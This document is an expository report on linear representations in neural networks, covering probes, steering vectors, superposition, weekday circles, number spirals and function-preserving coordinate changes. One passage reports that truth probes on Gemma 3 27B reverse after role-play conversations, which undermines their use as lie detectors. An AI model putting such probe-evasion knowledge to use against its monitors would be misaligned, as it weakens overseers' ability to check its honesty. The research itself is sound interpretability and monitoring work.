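# Linear representations and the meaning of coordinates in a neural network's latent space

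## Activations as points in a space with axes

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, an image or a sound, into lists of numbers. The list it computes at one place in the network for one input is an *activation*. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, four thousand numbers mark a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Researchers call the space containing the activations at a given place the *latent space* at that place. They use several terms for activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" and "activation" interchangeably, and other papers use "hidden state" or "embedding".

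Researchers search a network's activations for *concepts*, which are properties of the input such as gender, language or sentiment. Many papers call these features. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in latent space. It has become a common working assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022. Writing a direction down requires coordinates, one number per axis, but the axes themselves may not mean anything, and another network may not have the same ones.

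### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer*, a browser tool that runs GPT-2, an early and fairly small transformer, and displays each step of its computation. One example input is the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers users to". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

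A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". Each token has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses this ID to look up a vector in a large table. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives an illustration in which "cat" has the ID 1777, and row 1777 of the table holds a vector that begins with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. The ID is only a row number, so tokens with neighboring IDs need not be related in meaning. The vector is called the *token embedding*, and its values are set during training. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sentence. Newer models typically encode position later, inside the attention step, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

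From here on, each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains two blocks, attention and MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and updates the stream *x* twice:

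*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

If the stream at some position holds (1.0, 0.2) and the attention block outputs (−0.2, 0.4), the stream afterwards holds their sum, (0.8, 0.6). Real models also apply layer normalization, which rescales the vector before it enters each block. The formulas omit this step.

The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream vector at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It then compares the query at "to" with the keys at "to" and at every earlier position by taking *dot products*. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head mixes the values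 in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at "to", so the vector there comes to depend on "visualization", four tokens back.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to Elhage and colleagues, applies a nonlinear function to each number individually, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. Each unit in the middle list is a *neuron*. Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, −1) and uses the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the stream vector (0.8, 0.6), the weighted sum is 0.2, so the neuron's value is 0.2. For (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is −1.4, so the value is 0. The block multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's fixed output vector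 and adds the product to the stream.

Papers differ on how broadly they use the word "neuron". Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for numbers that have passed through a nonlinearity applied to each number separately, and call the rest "dimensions" or "units". This report keeps that distinction, so it calls a coordinate of the residual stream an axis, not a neuron.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the stream vector at "to" with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. This step is called the *unembedding*. The program divides the resulting scores by a setting called temperature, and softmax turns them into probabilities. In the example from Cho and colleagues, limited to five candidates, "visualize" gets 73 per cent, "create" 16 and "see" 7 at a low temperature, and 22, 21 and 20 per cent at a high one. The activations are identical in both cases because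 temperature is applied only after they are computed. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Axes, directions and angles

To illustrate the geometry, suppose model A places three words in a two-dimensional space: "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" at (−0.6, 0.8). All three points lie at distance 1 from the origin, which simplifies the arithmetic.

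The *native axes* are the ones in which the network stores its activations, one number per axis. "Dog" has 0.8 on A's first native axis and 0.6 on its second. The native axes form a *basis*, a set of axes in which every point has exactly one list of coordinates. Many other bases can describe the same points. For example, the first axis could run through "dog" and the second through "car", since these are at right angles. In that basis "dog" is (1, 0), "car" is (0, 1), and "cat" is (0.8, −0.6), although none of the points has moved.

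A *direction* is a line through the space, with one way along it counted as positive. It can lie along a native axis, like (1, 0), or combine several, like (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of an activation with a vector of length 1 in that direction measures how far the activation extends along it. For example, "cat" extends 0.8 along the "dog" direction. Braun uses the same quantity to define the strength of a concept. He splits an activation into a part along the concept's direction and a part perpendicular to it, and takes the size of the first part as the strength.

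To compare two activations regardless of their size, researchers divide their dot product by both lengths. The result is the *cosine* of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In model A the cosine is 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", −0.6 for "cat" and "car", and 0 for "dog" and "car". Doubling "dog" to (1.6, 1.2) would double its dot product with "cat" but leave the cosine at 0.8.

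### Reading a concept and changing it

A *probe* is a linear function fitted to activations to read a concept from them. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) still describes probes as simple linear or logistic regressions. In model A, a probe for the concept "animal" can use the weights (3, −1). These give "cat" a score of 3, "dog" 1.8 and "car" −2.6, so a threshold of zero separates the animals from the car.

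This proves nothing with three points, because some line will separate almost any small set. Real probes must be tested on held-out examples. Even then, as Zhang and colleagues stress, high accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded. One way to find out whether the model uses it is to intervene.

The usual way to intervene is to add a *steering vector* to the activations to change how strongly the concept appears in the model's behaviour. This vector is commonly the mean activation over inputs that have the property minus the mean over inputs that lack it. In model A, the mean of "cat" and "dog" is (0.9, 0.3), and subtracting "car" gives (1.5, −0.5). Adding this vector to "car" moves it to the animals' mean and raises its probe score from −2.6 to 2.4. Multiplying the vector by a constant adjusts the strength of the intervention. In a real network, if the later layers respond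 to the altered activation as they would to an animal, the direction plays a part in the computation.

### The same arrangement in other coordinates

A second model, B, is A turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Each point (*x*, *y*) goes to (−*y*, *x*), so "cat" is at (0, 1), "dog" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "car" at (−0.8, −0.6). This is a *rotation*, a change that keeps all distances and angles; the term here also covers mirror images. The cosines within B are therefore the same as in A: 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", −0.6 for "cat" and "car", and 0 for "dog" and "car". The two models can't be told apart by comparing only which words are close to which.

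Comparing raw coordinates across the models gives a very different impression. The cosines between A's points and B's are:

| | B's cat (0, 1) | B's dog (−0.6, 0.8) | B's car (−0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cat (1, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| A's dog (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| A's car (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

A's "car" has the same coordinates as B's "dog", and A's "dog" points in the opposite direction from B's "car". Each word's vector in A is at right angles to its vector in B. The "animal" probe also fails on B. With weights (3, −1), it scores all three words below zero, so it classifies none of them as animals. Rotating the weights along with the points, to (1, 3), restores the original scores of 3, 1.8 and −2.6.

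Something similar happens with trained networks. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes a small autoencoder trained several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The network compresses each image to two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and rebuilds the image from them. The distances between the points stayed approximately the same from run to run, but the coordinates changed. The paper also compares two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, across about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, about what unrelated vectors would give in a space of many dimensions. The autoencoder is the closer parallel to models A and B because its runs shared data and design. FastText and Word2Vec were trained on different data, so rotation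 may not be the only reason their coordinates disagree.

An *invertible linear map* is any linear change of axes that can be undone, and it may stretch or shear the space. Doubling the first coordinate is an example, since halving it restores the original. In model A, this doubling moves "dog" to (1.6, 0.6) and "car" to (−1.2, 0.8). The cosine between those two falls from 0 to about −0.58, and the cosine between "cat" and "dog" rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. The map loses no information, so a refitted probe could still separate the animals from the car, even though the similarities have changed.

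### Three questions that can have different answers

Whether concepts are directions is a question about the geometry of information within a single model. Any direction counts, whether or not it aligns with a native axis. Most of the evidence comes from probes and steering vectors.

To show that single axes carry meaning within a model, one has to show that the native axes stand out from the many other directions in the same space. A neuron that responds only to French text is evidence of this, but a "French" direction spread over a thousand coordinates is not, though it may track French text very well.

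Coordinates mean the same thing in two models if the number in a given position, such as the fifth, has the same significance in both models' activations. If so, a probe or steering vector can be carried from one model to the other unchanged.

A network can represent features linearly without aligning them with its axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) list linearity and alignment with the axes as separate properties, and they expect linearity to be widespread and alignment to occur only sometimes. The architecture alone is also not enough to determine whether the axes are meaningful. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that theory suggests the stream's individual coordinates should have no special significance, but in practice they do.

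Axes can be informative within each model and still not correspond between models. In model A, the first axis has a value of 1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and −0.6 for "car", so it works as an "animal" axis. In model B, the second axis has those values. Axes can also correspond without being individually meaningful. An exact copy of a model shares every coordinate with the original, even if no one could name a meaning for any single axis. The copy would also share any concept that is not a direction. For example, Lee and colleagues review studies which found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

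## What the linear representation hypothesis says and how well it holds

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues studied the word vectors inside recurrent language models, which read text one word at a time. They found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Regularities like this let one solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing "woman" − "man" + "king" and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

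GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test but less than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger test from 2016, according to a survey by Lee and colleagues. Constant offsets evidently hold for some relations but not others.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" first appeared in 1976, in a psychology paper about how people picture numbers along a line. Its present meaning comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Lee and colleagues trace the surge in papers after 2022 to that work.

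### Several claims under one name

"The model represents gender linearly" can mean several things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims and distinguishes four of them.

In the oldest version of the hypothesis, changing a concept moves the activation by the same vector every time, as in the word analogies. Steering vectors rely on this. In a second, less demanding version, some linear function of the activation recovers the concept, which is what a probe tests. Suppose "man" lies at (0, 2), "woman" at (3, 0), "king" at (0, 1) and "queen" at (1, 5). Only the two female words have a first coordinate above 0.5, so a probe can read gender perfectly. But the first version fails, because the step from "man" to "woman" is (3, −2) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 4).

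A third version describes the whole activation as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

*h* = *b* + *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …

Here *h* is the activation, *b* is a constant vector, *w*₁ is the direction of the first concept and *x*₁ is its strength. In the fourth version, a concept can take up several dimensions, for example a plane. A line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin is called a *subspace*.

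In 2024 Smith distinguished a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all their concepts linearly, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them linearly. One solid counterexample would refute the strong form.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how some of these versions relate at the last step of a language model. They define a concept through *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "roi" and "reine" in French. In the subspace version, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points the same way for every pair. In the measurement version, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention version, a steering vector changes the concept without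 changing others.

The first notion leads to the second in one step. At the unembedding, a word's score is *h* · *u*, where *h* is the final activation and *u* is the word's vector. After softmax, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is just the difference between their scores:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king))

If every female-minus-male difference is a positive multiple of one vector *g*, then for every pair, *h* · *g* gives these log odds up to a scale factor, so *g* is a probe for gender.

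Steering takes more care because changing one concept can also change another. Let *g* be (1, 0), and let the French-minus-English difference be (0.5, 1). Adding *g* to the activation raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "roi" against "king" by 0.5. Adding (1, −0.5) instead still raises the first log odds by 1 but leaves the second unchanged. The right vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the right one for changing it, and Park and colleagues define a special inner product that converts one into the other.

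They tested the theory on LLaMA-2, an open language model. According to the survey's summary, gender, plurals, translation and the link between countries and capitals all had linear representations in the model's last layer, but the relation between a part and its whole did not.

### Fitting more concepts than dimensions

A language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has axes. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register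 at half their true strength.

In what Elhage, Hume and colleagues call *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The resulting interference is tolerable because few concepts are present at once. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear function can still recover the concept, from non-linear superposition, where it cannot.

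In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions *d* a space needs to store *m* possible concepts linearly, if at most *k* of them are present in any input. If the activation is a sum of concept directions and any decoding method is allowed, *d* is about *k* log(*m*/*k*), by a classical result from signal processing called compressed sensing. If a linear probe has to recover each concept to within a small error ε, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because *d* must be at least of the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*).

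A dimension of *k*² log *m* is enough because randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each concept that is present disturbs the probe for another only slightly. If each disturbance is smaller than ε/*k*, then *k* of them add up to less than ε. Doubling *k* halves the allowed disturbance, which takes about four times as many dimensions, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of *k*.

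These growth rates have unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many concepts a particular model holds. They do show that the requirement grows much faster with the number of simultaneous concepts than with the number of possible concepts. Going from a thousand possible concepts to a million only doubles log *m*, while going from ten simultaneous concepts to twenty quadruples *k*².

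Accurate readout requires each concept's *probe* to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, but the directions themselves can lie close together. This matters when reading other papers, because researchers often take perpendicular concept directions as a sign that a model keeps the concepts apart. The result concerns what a network could do. Trained networks also contain some neurons that respond to a single concept, so superposition may not fully explain how they represent concepts.

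### Evidence from probes

The best-known test of linear readout uses Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model trained to produce legal moves from sequences of earlier moves alone, with no board as input. Non-linear probes recovered the board position from the model's activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like clear evidence of a non-linear representation.

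A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned this reading by using linear probes to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The probes were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when classifying by colour, according to Lee and colleagues. When they classified by player, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracy by layer for the same distinction, rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last. Each of its probes mapped an activation of 512 numbers to one of three states for each square.

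The rules explain why the second question suits the network. To find a legal move, the network only has to track which discs belong to the player about to move, and the same rule then works for both players. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, since "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. No single linear function can compute colour from those two facts, even if the network represents each one linearly.

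*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy with an unsupervised method. This strengthens the case that such models track the board, but it doesn't further test whether they represent it linearly.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can score well even on an untrained network. They took points on a square, each described by two numbers, transformed them with 256 fixed random cosine functions, and passed the result through a two-layer network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two original numbers almost perfectly. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough random curves can approximate almost any smooth function, including a straight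 line.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activations from the two numbers. In a network 1,024 units wide, trained to report the two numbers with a penalty on large weights, the numbers explained 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. They explained 78 per cent without the penalty and about 20 per cent in the untrained network. Forward probes, which predict the numbers from the activations, had nearly perfect scores on all three networks. On the reverse test and two others, six pretrained vision models showed more linear structure than random networks but far less than the ideal.

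A model that represents many things outside the experimenter's list will score low on the reverse test, even if it represents the listed factors as clean directions. So the result doesn't refute the readout version, but it does mean that a high probe score is weak evidence unless some comparison could have failed. The Othello work includes such a comparison, since the probes for black and white failed on the same network.

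### Evidence from interventions

Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. In the Othello model, adding vectors that changed the represented board also changed the model's moves in a controlled way. In a well-known example from a large model, Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One of these directions was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

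This is good evidence for that direction in that model, but results differ for other relations. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on facts such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. Merullo and colleagues tested whether one linear map could turn the subject's activation into the answer's. This tended to work when the subject and answer appeared together often in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, and to fail when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives.

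### Circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known exception in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They clustered the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and looked at the shape each cluster traced out. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

A circular arrangement of concepts is a problem for the hypothesis. If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate doesn't distinguish them. Projecting onto a different line can separate those two days, but no line preserves the cyclic order of all seven, because any order along a line has a first and a last day. No single vector moves each day to the next, either. The step from Monday to Tuesday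 is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

The circle still has a lot of linear structure, though. Monday is the only day with a first coordinate above 0.8, so a linear probe with a threshold can pick it out, and similar probes can pick out the other days. The circle also lies in a plane, and rotating that plane by about 51 degrees, a linear operation, moves each day to the next.

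| Version of the hypothesis | What it would require | Does the circle satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | One vector turns each day into the next | No |
| Readout of a single day | A linear score separates Monday from the rest | Yes |
| One concept, one direction | A position along one line gives the day's place in the week | No |
| Subspace | A plane contains the whole concept | Yes |
| Sum of concepts | The activation is a sum of separate parts | Yes, if a part may be a plane |

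Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the subspace sense, but they dispute the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. They call a multi-dimensional concept *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because one can treat them as two separate concepts. The two coordinates of a weekday pass it, because if the first is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78.

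The models also use the circle. Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a shape doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

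It is less clear whether the gaps between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim repeated this more carefully on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. When they pushed the activation along the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure hour barely changed. An equal push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

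The weekday circle behaves like seven separate states arranged in a ring. The time of day varies mostly along its own direction, almost at right angles to the circle's plane, as one would expect from the simpler linear picture.

### Spirals and onions

Language models can represent numbers using a line combined with several circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. It models the activation for a number *a* as a linear combination of *a* and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/*T*, for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term grows steadily with *a* while the others repeat, so the points trace a generalised spiral. The terms with period 10 track the last digit. The cosine with period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a single direction represents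 whether a number is even.

To test the spiral formula, they inserted activations rebuilt from it into GPT-J during addition problems and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The original activations raised it by 8.34 and the spiral versions by 7.21. Activations rebuilt from the nine directions along which the originals vary most raised it by 6.13, and those rebuilt from a polynomial curve by 3.09. The spiral fit less well on other arithmetic. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions, so the formula probably leaves out something that GPT-J uses for tasks other than addition.

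Like the weekday circle, the spiral lies in a subspace of a few dimensions. A much smaller network provides a stronger counterexample. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Such a network has to store the whole sequence in one activation. Under the linear hypothesis, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace.

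The smallest networks instead stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, nesting the symbols like the layers of an onion. This is roughly how the number 4.72 holds the digits 4, 7 and 2. No linear function of 4.72 returns the 7, because one has to subtract the 4 first.

Csordás and colleagues tested both accounts by trying to replace individual symbols in the stored sequence. In networks with 48 units, swapping linear subspaces succeeded 0 per cent of the time, and an edit that respected the scales succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The figures were 18 and 91 per cent with 256 units, and 100 and 94 per cent with 1,024 units, so the largest networks had a separate subspace for each position.

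This result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, even in its subspace version, and shows that training can find solutions that linear tools miss completely. But the counterexample comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, and it faded as the networks grew, so it is not a reason to assume that onion representations are common in large transformers.

### Directions that change during a conversation

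Most probing studies fit a direction on short, isolated inputs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether such a direction still represents the same thing many messages later. They wrote yes-or-no questions, paired each with both answers, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe fitted on questions with no earlier conversation separated true answers from false ones. The researchers then asked questions after various conversations and compared the probe's scores for the true and false answers.

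In the first conversation, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the probe's scores reversed, so that it scored false answers as true. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed as well. The truth probe might have been measuring which answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe on examples with and without opposite-day prompts, so that it had to track truth in both cases.

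The new probe was also unstable. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it played a character who taught about chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. Basic science questions roughly kept their starting scores, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so the probe scored the factual answers as false. This happened even though the researchers were only replaying conversations the model had not written. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Steering along a fixed direction also had very different effects at different points.

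Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role and represents what is true for that role. If so, the activations may be just as linear at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, but the direction does not keep its meaning. This is a serious problem for using a truth probe as a lie detector, because the probe is least reliable on the topics where the conversation has drifted.

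### Why training might produce linear structure

One reason to expect linear representations is that a neuron can detect a concept stored as a direction with a single weighted sum. This explains why linear storage would be useful, but not why training would produce it.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive linear representations from next-word prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, each word corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The log odds of "queen" against "king" equal the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. If gender is independent of the other concepts, then in any context that leaves gender open, a well-trained model gives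 "queen" against "king" the same odds as "woman" against "man". The two difference vectors therefore have the same dot product with every such context vector. Within the space those context vectors span, the two differences are equal, and the four words form the parallelogram from the word analogies.

A second argument covers contexts that do determine the gender. After a context that requires a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the difference vector. In this situation, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is known to converge to the direction that separates the two groups of contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts, not on the word pair, so the difference vectors for all the pairs end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified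 loss with the context vectors held fixed.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a related result about how many dimensions a linear representation needs. It considers a network that classifies inputs, where the log odds of the classes depend linearly on some hidden variables. The network does best when its log odds match the true ones. Because its last step is also linear, the part of the activation used in that step must then be a linear function of the hidden variables. An exact match is possible only if the activation has at least as many dimensions as the classes need. With fewer, the best solution is generally non-linear. In simulations that needed eight dimensions, non-linear encoders beat linear ones at every size tested below eight, and both were nearly perfect from eight upwards.

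The recurrent networks loosely fit this pattern, since the small ones use onion representations and the large ones use subspaces, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Both proofs also assume some linearity from the start. Jiang and colleagues assume discrete concepts and probabilities computed from a dot product, and Zhou and Klindt assume log odds that are linear in the hidden variables.

Other concepts lie on curves because their words follow a different pattern in the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models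 learn these patterns, so each month receives a sine and a cosine as coordinates, which puts the twelve months on a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same mathematics puts them on an open, rippled curve from which a linear probe can still read the date. The circle of months remained in embeddings of moderate size even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words are also seasonal.

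*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and recovers the circle of fifths from the names of musical chords. Together with the account of analogies, this suggests that, as a rule of thumb, independent yes-or-no properties produce straight offsets and properties with a continuous or cyclic order produce curves.

There is an unexplained gap between these theories and the experiments. The proof by Jiang and colleagues covers only the activation just before the unembedding. Yet, as Lee and colleagues point out, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and several of the non-linear shapes turned up near the end of the network.

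### Whether the weak form can be false

The strong form is false, at least for some networks. Most papers rely on the weak form, and Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could count against it. The weak form claims only that some concepts are represented linearly, so a defender can reply that any concept found to be non-linear wasn't one of them. Positive results are also hard to combine. One study of "gender" may compare "king" with "queen" while another looks for bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another, which has a different latent space. Even so, many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, without testing it on the concept and layer they study.

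Their remedy is to specify, for each claim, the model, the place in the network, the concept, the set of inputs and the tolerated error. Each claim should also be identified as one about formation, meaning that a linear function can recover the concept, or about use, meaning that changing the representation changes the output accordingly. Claims this specific can be tested and found false. In the Othello network, for instance, the formation claim holds for "mine or yours" but fails for "black or white".

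Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how the concept is defined. The survey lists the weekday circle among its counterexamples to linearity, but its definition allows the target to be several numbers. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe to two numbers, the sine and cosine of the day's angle. If the concept is that pair, the weekday is linear by the survey's definition, though a linear probe on the same plane cannot recover the day as a single number from 1 to 7.

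## Why one function can be computed in many coordinate systems

In the toy example, models A and B placed the same three words at different coordinates. We can also rewrite a real transformer's weights so that its activations get new coordinates while every output stays the same. This is a *function-preserving change of coordinates*. Which changes preserve the function depends on where in the network we make them, because some operations use only dot products and others treat each coordinate separately.

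### Dot products at the output

The last step of a language model is the simplest case. With *l* for the final activation and *g* for a word's unembedding vector, the word's score, or *logit*, is *l* · *g*. Park and colleagues point out that the probabilities stay the same under the replacement

*g* → *Ag* + *b*

*l* → *A*⁻ᵀ*l*

Here *A* is any invertible matrix and *b* is any fixed vector. *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of *A*: invert the matrix, then swap its rows and columns. Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other transposes it, so the new logit is

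(*A*⁻ᵀ*l*) · (*Ag* + *b*) = *l* · (*A*⁻¹*Ag*) + (*A*⁻ᵀ*l*) · *b* = *l* · *g* + (*A*⁻ᵀ*l*) · *b*

The last term depends on the context but not on the word, so it adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change.

Suppose *l* = (1, 2) and two words have the vectors *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (0, 1). The logits are 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 27 and 73 per cent. Let *A* have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let *b* be zero. Then *g*₁ stays at (1, 0) and *g*₂ moves to (1, 1). The inverse transpose of *A* has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so *l* moves to (1, 1). The new logits are (1, 1) · (1, 0) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, 1) = 2, as before, but the angle between the two word vectors has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees.

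The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that the objective does not determine an inner product, the rule that defines how long a vector is and which directions are perpendicular. They derive their own inner product from the additional principle that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular.

### The residual stream

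Most places inside a transformer allow less freedom than this.

| Place | Changes that leave the output the same | What rules out other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole stream, and uniform rescaling | Normalization divides by the vector's length |
| MLP neurons | Reordering, and in some designs rescaling | The nonlinearity acts on each number separately |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible linear map within a head | Nothing |
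| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | A scaled rotation of each pair of coordinates | The encoding turns each pair at its own speed |
| Values | Any invertible linear map within a head | Nothing |

To rotate the stream, we rotate everything that writes to it (the embeddings and each block's output weights and output biases) and everything that reads from it (each block's input weights and the unembedding). A dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together, so each block computes exactly what it did before. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this by following the rotated stream through the network one operation at a time.

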